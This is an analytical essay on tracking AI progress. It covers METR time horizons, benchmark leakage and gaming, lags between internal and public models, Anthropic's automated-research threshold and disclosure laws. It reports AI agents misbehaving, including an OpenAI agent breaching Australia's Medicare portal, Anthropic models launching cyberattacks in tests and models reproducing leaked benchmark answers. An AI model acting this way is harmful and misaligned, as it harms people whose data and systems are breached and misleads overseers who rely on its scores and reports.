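Estimating how long tasks take people is much cheaper than timing them, and may harm the results less than one would expect. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in METR's human times widened the confidence intervals for time horizons by only 14%, although an error shared by all the estimates would matter more.

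Delays in testing are harder to avoid. METR warns on its results page that, because its capacity is limited, it may take some time to measure a new model or may skip it. In early October, the latest update listed there was from 8 May, according to Metavert, and Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no measured horizon. At METR's various doubling times, the longest horizon would have grown by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 in those five months, while METR's chart, the best known in the field, stayed the same.

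Cotra doubts that very long tasks of the right kind are common, since companies nearly always split projects that take years into smaller pieces. If AIs could also split up projects, an AI that consistently completed 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size.

Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. But it might work for a surprisingly large class of projects. If it does, AI could become able to complete enormous projects while its measured horizon was still two weeks, and METR's chart would not show the change. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by how many days or months a large team would need. That would be a better guide in such cases, though timing whole teams would cost even more than timing individuals.

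### Scores that are too high

Tests can also make models look better than they are. When OpenAI checked leading models from three companies for leaked answers to SWE-bench Verified, all of them could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. The material is public, so the models' training data included it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it already had that information. Those 31 problems are worth 6 percentage points, as much as the best score had gained in six months.

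OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. A model that solved only the sound tasks could score no more than about 70%, so roughly ten points or more of the top score came from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had checks so incomplete that an unfinished fix could pass.

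Much of the rise was probably still real. Even if the best model had passed every broken task, it would have needed to solve 72% of the sound ones to score 80.3%. Eight months earlier, the best model at the time had solved at most 33% of the sound tasks. Leaked answers could explain some of that improvement, but OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of leakage than on the older benchmark.

Narrow training can inflate a score even if no test tasks have leaked. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in METR's original set were in the length range that mattered most for the leading models of the time. A developer could train a model on similar machine-learning and cybersecurity problems so that it passes one or two more of those tasks. If only those 14 tasks counted, going from 7 passes to 9 would make the model's horizon about 1.8 times as long, which equals three months of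 progress at the recent pace. This isn't evidence that any developer has done so.

Leaks and narrow training may explain part of the gap Naam and Hong found between test scores and performance on real work. But real assignments are messier and harder to check than test tasks, so models could do worse on them even if METR's scores were accurate.

These errors and the earlier ones affect different judgments, so they don't cancel out. Leaked answers can lead someone who relies on published scores to overrate how useful the products on sale are for everyday work, while saturation and small budgets can lead them to underrate what a developer could achieve internally with its best model and a lot of money.

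### What METR repaired in November

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes longer tasks, judgement tasks and an appendix of diagnostics for the time horizons. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had recommended reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks.

The longer tasks keep the test from saturating for now. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of 40 hours is 1.3 doublings above the old limit of 16 hours, or roughly five months of progress at the recent pace. The new tasks may allow measurements well beyond 40 hours, but the horizon will double every 3.6 months if the trend continues.

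METR's previous fix to its test helped only briefly. In January it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which lowered the top of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and the top of its interval was more than five times the estimate. Unless METR keeps adding tasks, its test will probably become this imprecise again during 2027.

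The judgement tasks fill a more important gap, since a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would need good judgement, but they don't yet provide a trend to extrapolate. Nobody can say how many months separate a rating of "borderline above the bar" from the level of a top researcher. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

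Longer tasks don't prevent cheating, and they may give models more opportunities for it. They also don't solve the problem that outside testers have smaller budgets than developers. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed came mainly from the company's own records and staff, which few outsiders can access.

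## What AI companies know before the public does

An AI company's staff can be using a new model while outsiders are still testing the previous one. In 2026 this head start seems to have been about two to three months. At today's pace of progress, that leaves outsiders only slightly behind, but it would leave them far behind if the pace rose sharply.

### How far ahead the internal models are

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its employees were using an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), employees used it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, though a smaller one than Mythos Preview had been in April, and said it had no plans to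 release it.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it fell short in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). On 5 December both companies announced cryptographic discoveries they had made while testing models they have not released.

The table shows the shortest gap that the public dates allow in three cases.

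| Model | In existence by | What followed | Shortest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, for selected users | Claude Fable 5, with a similar score, went on sale in June | About two months |
| Model 2 | 15 July 2026 | Anthropic disclosed it on 14 August | One month before the public knew of it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Five to seven weeks |

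Staff had each model for some time before the date in the second column, so the usual wait for a comparable public model is probably two to three months. Three cases from two companies are too few to give a more precise figure.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) fits this estimate. The study covered AI agents used inside four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, between 16 February and 16 March. According to a machine-written summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, none of the companies' internal models was significantly more capable than the best model that any developer had publicly documented by 19 May. If that is right, any large lead in mid-March had become public knowledge about two months later.

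The lead can be smaller when measured in ability. *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (凤凰网, 2026) relays an X user's figures, which put Model 2 at 162.8 on Anthropic's capabilities index and Mythos 5 at 161.3. At the recent pace of 29 points a year, that 1.5-point gap is 19 days of progress. dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the internal models on METR's chart have the same dates as public ones and scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress. But these comparisons measure the lead on the day of a release, when it is smallest, and it then grows until the next release.

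A rival can also close the gap. Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro matched its estimated score. The public therefore had a model about as capable, at least on that index, long before Fable 5.

The index leaves out how much computing power a company gives its own models. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whose rough guess is that companies run their AIs with about 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run shows that the difference can be enormous.

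The amount of progress a delay hides from the public equals the length of the delay times the pace of progress. Anthropic's index used to rise by 15 points a year, so a two-month delay hid 2.5 points. At 29 points a year, it hides nearly five. If automated research raised the pace to ten times the old one, a two-month delay would hide 25 points, or 20 months of progress at the old pace. Companies could therefore become much less transparent even if their delays stayed the same length.

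### How public models can hide an acceleration

Suppose a company's best internal model gains two points every month. In April the company releases its best model, and until October it releases only cheaper, weaker ones. A chart of released models shows a big step in April and then six flat months, while the staff see a steady climb.

Something similar happened at Anthropic. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the next public models after Mythos Preview, did not score higher than it, so by the summer the public scores looked like a single jump. METR's chart also includes internal models, up to one labelled Model 4, and their scores kept rising.

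This doesn't rule out a jump. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, and found that this also fit the data well. If the faster pace began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, as it might if researchers needed time to learn to use the model, the new line was 1.69 times as steep. METR's figure, with no jump, is 1.9 times.

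These are one commenter's fits to a handful of points with wide error bars, but the choice between them matters for forecasts. A pace of 1.63 times the old one adds about 24 points a year, five fewer than METR's line. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently, which would mean that it is still rising. An outsider with only the released models would have no basis for choosing between these accounts.

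### Incidents and discoveries that came out late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

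Anthropic disclosed a comparable case at the end of July, when it said that three of its models, one of them unreleased, had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. SiliconANGLE reports that these incidents led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from models tampering with the systems they work in, from "very low" to "low". An unreleased model can therefore affect people outside the company before they know it exists.

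The public sometimes learns of a problem late because the company didn't know about it either. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen use of its models for chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so stricter disclosure rules would not have helped until someone found it.

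Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first, then announced on 5 December that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

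Withholding the methods is easy to defend, because publishing early would help attackers most. Security researchers usually give a software maker weeks or months to fix a flaw before they publish it, and replacing cryptography across the internet takes far longer than patching one program. People who rely on these algorithms can't judge their own risk while the methods are secret, but the governments that have to organise the replacement already know.

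The delay over Medicare is harder to justify, because a company can have good reasons for not telling the public that don't apply to the people affected. Whoever ran the portal needed the information to find out what the agent had taken and fix the vulnerability, and OpenAI could have told them privately. If OpenAI took weeks to discover what its agent had done, part of the delay was a failure of monitoring.

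### The case for secrecy

Anthropic gave a commercial reason for its redactions, saying the details could help rivals speed up. This can also be a safety argument, because if every developer speeds up, everyone has less time to prepare. Even without the details, news that one company has pulled ahead may lead others to cut corners to catch up.

Internal models are also often unfinished. Further training can change their scores, and the company may abandon a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Announcing every promising test result would cause many false alarms. Thieves could also learn which models are worth stealing from descriptions of exceptionally capable ones.

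Companies may also be punished for disclosing more than they have to. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits Anthropic with voluntarily revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information. If the only result is bad headlines, other companies will learn to publish less.

These reasons are stronger for methods than for results. A competitor can't copy a training technique just from learning that a company's best internal model is five points ahead of its best public one. *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (Bengio and Stix, 2025) argues that companies' private development of AI is itself a serious threat to society. Publishing such figures would address part of that problem with little harm to the companies.

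### The threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

Several developers have named in advance a level of automated research that they would treat as dangerous or as an early warning. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework put its highest level at the point where AI brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for several months running. Anthropic's threshold is lower. Cotra summarises its Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, as two conditions:

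- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the company's policy. Anthropic first applied the threshold in the same report and concluded that its models had not reached it. It was less confident in this conclusion than in its earlier assessments because its most concrete tests had saturated and it saw early signs of acceleration.

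METR read a private version of Anthropic's report, and Brinsa compares its wording with that of the public version. In public, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

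The two versions are consistent. If Anthropic privately gave a 35% chance that the true factor was above 2, "not yet" would have been its best guess and "plausible" would also have been accurate. But a reader of the public version could have thought the chance was 2%. The estimate of 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold of 2, and such estimates are uncertain by tens of per cent, so the public sentence left out the most important fact about the measurement.

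In its review of 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Both judgements can be right, because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives.

Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends partly on how one reads it. Cotra thinks it has. The first condition only requires Anthropic to *expect* a doubling, and a company at 1.97 with early signs of acceleration would need a reason not to expect one. A stricter reader could point out that METR compared the recent pace with Anthropic's average between March 2024 and October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which may have been higher. METR's guess about AI's share also implies that AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7, which is not enough if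 AI has to account for the entire doubling.

Another measure supports the company's view that the models had not replaced its researchers. On CoBench, a set of tasks from Anthropic's research, Model 2 succeeded 62.8% of the time and Anthropic's human researchers 85%, according to 凤凰网. About three months earlier, Mythos Preview had scored eight points lower than Model 2. At that rate, the models would match the researchers around spring 2027, although the last tasks may well be the hardest.

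Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Investors therefore got a clearer warning than readers of the risk report had. Companies that sell shares have to describe their material risks and can be sued for misleading buyers, but they have few comparable duties to everyone else.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is the law that deals most directly with internal models. It applies in full to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of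 that risk, normally every three months.

The summaries are exempt from public records requests. The public gets a report only when the developer releases a model, so there might never be one for a model like Model 2. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition of such an incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a breach of an Australian data portal with minor effects would probably not count.

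The California law also requires developers to follow their own published frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This gives a voluntary threshold some legal force. But the developer chooses the threshold and can change it by publishing the new version with a justification. The law also exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would very likely be exempt, since it matched Anthropic's central estimate.

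New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained on more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. But most of these duties concern models on the European market. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and one of its recitals excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others. That exclusion may or may not cover a model that writes a company's training code.

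None of the three laws requires a company to tell the public how capable its best internal model is or how fast its research is speeding up. California's comes closest, but the regular reports it requires are about catastrophic risk, so a company that sincerely considers that risk low can say so every quarter while the pace of its research doubles.

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed in *Time* that companies tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, even if the model is still in development. METR has focused more on who checks the companies. METR (2026) recommended in May that Anthropic report measures that would give earlier notice of progress in AI research. Its newer agreements let it disclose whether a company has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted parts.

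Those terms are better than earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, although Anthropic redacted nothing. In the study of four companies, any participant could have withdrawn without the public learning of it, according to the machine-written summary.

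All of these arrangements depend on the company's consent. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena could give legislators the redacted evidence, but it produces only one set of documents at one moment. A duty to report the same few figures every month would be better for detecting a change of pace.

### Whether anyone would respond to an alarm

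More disclosure helps only if people act on it. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that no event before AGI arrives would make people agree that it was time to prepare.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups of three. If each of the three had acted as people do alone, the figure would have been about 98% (1 − 0.25³). People looked to see whether the others were worried, saw calm faces and stayed in their seats. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm, besides telling people about a fire, lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so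 nobody feels foolish for leaving.

He argued that AI has no equivalent, because experts have never agreed on which achievement would show that AGI was close. At a conference, he asked a panel to name the least impressive thing they were certain AI would not do within two years. After a silence, two people gave tentative answers. One named high scores on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, and within months AI made an unexpected advance on that test.

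In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, says the figure mainly reflects how many basic disputes remain open. He expects people to settle them only when it is too late to change course, so he wants AI development to pause now.

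The history of climate science makes such a delay believable. Cotra (2026) recounts in *Science and speculation* that in 1896 Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, and that scientists took about 80 more years to reach a consensus. Cotra also values slow standards of proof because they let people with different starting assumptions agree on the same facts. But a process that takes decades can't settle a question about 2027.

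Irving's comparison with climate doesn't fix a weakness in his argument. If unresolved disagreement is a reason to act, somebody still has to decide which disagreements count, since people also disagree about many dangers that never arrive. His case for a pause depends on his estimate of the risk being roughly right, and that estimate is disputed.

Events in the autumn of 2026 give some reason to think that warnings can get attention. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over fears about AI safety. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, reports that the news reached the top of the *Wall Street Journal*'s home page while dozens of politicians in the United States and elsewhere called for new safety rules. Such a response would have been hard to imagine in 2017, when Yudkowsky wrote that people who worried about AGI risked looking foolish.

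A resignation set off the calls for new rules, even though OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium Prize problem in the same week. This fits his account surprisingly well, because people in the smoke-filled room were also waiting for somebody else to stand up. Public reaction may therefore depend on when a respected insider decides to speak, which may not be when the evidence is strongest.

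Attention also falls short of what Yudkowsky was asking for. A fire alarm works partly because everyone in the building knows to leave, but people disagree about how to respond to warnings about AI. Irving wants a pause and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on the industry to slow down, while Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would rather make society more resilient. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a struggle to turn the industry's warnings into action, and *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) complains that Coxon did not answer the most essential question, what people are supposed to do.

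Anthropic set a numerical threshold in advance, meant to serve as a warning. When one of its own indicators stood at 1.97, the company told the public that the threshold had not been reached. Outsiders learned nearly three months later how close the indicator had been, and they still disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed.
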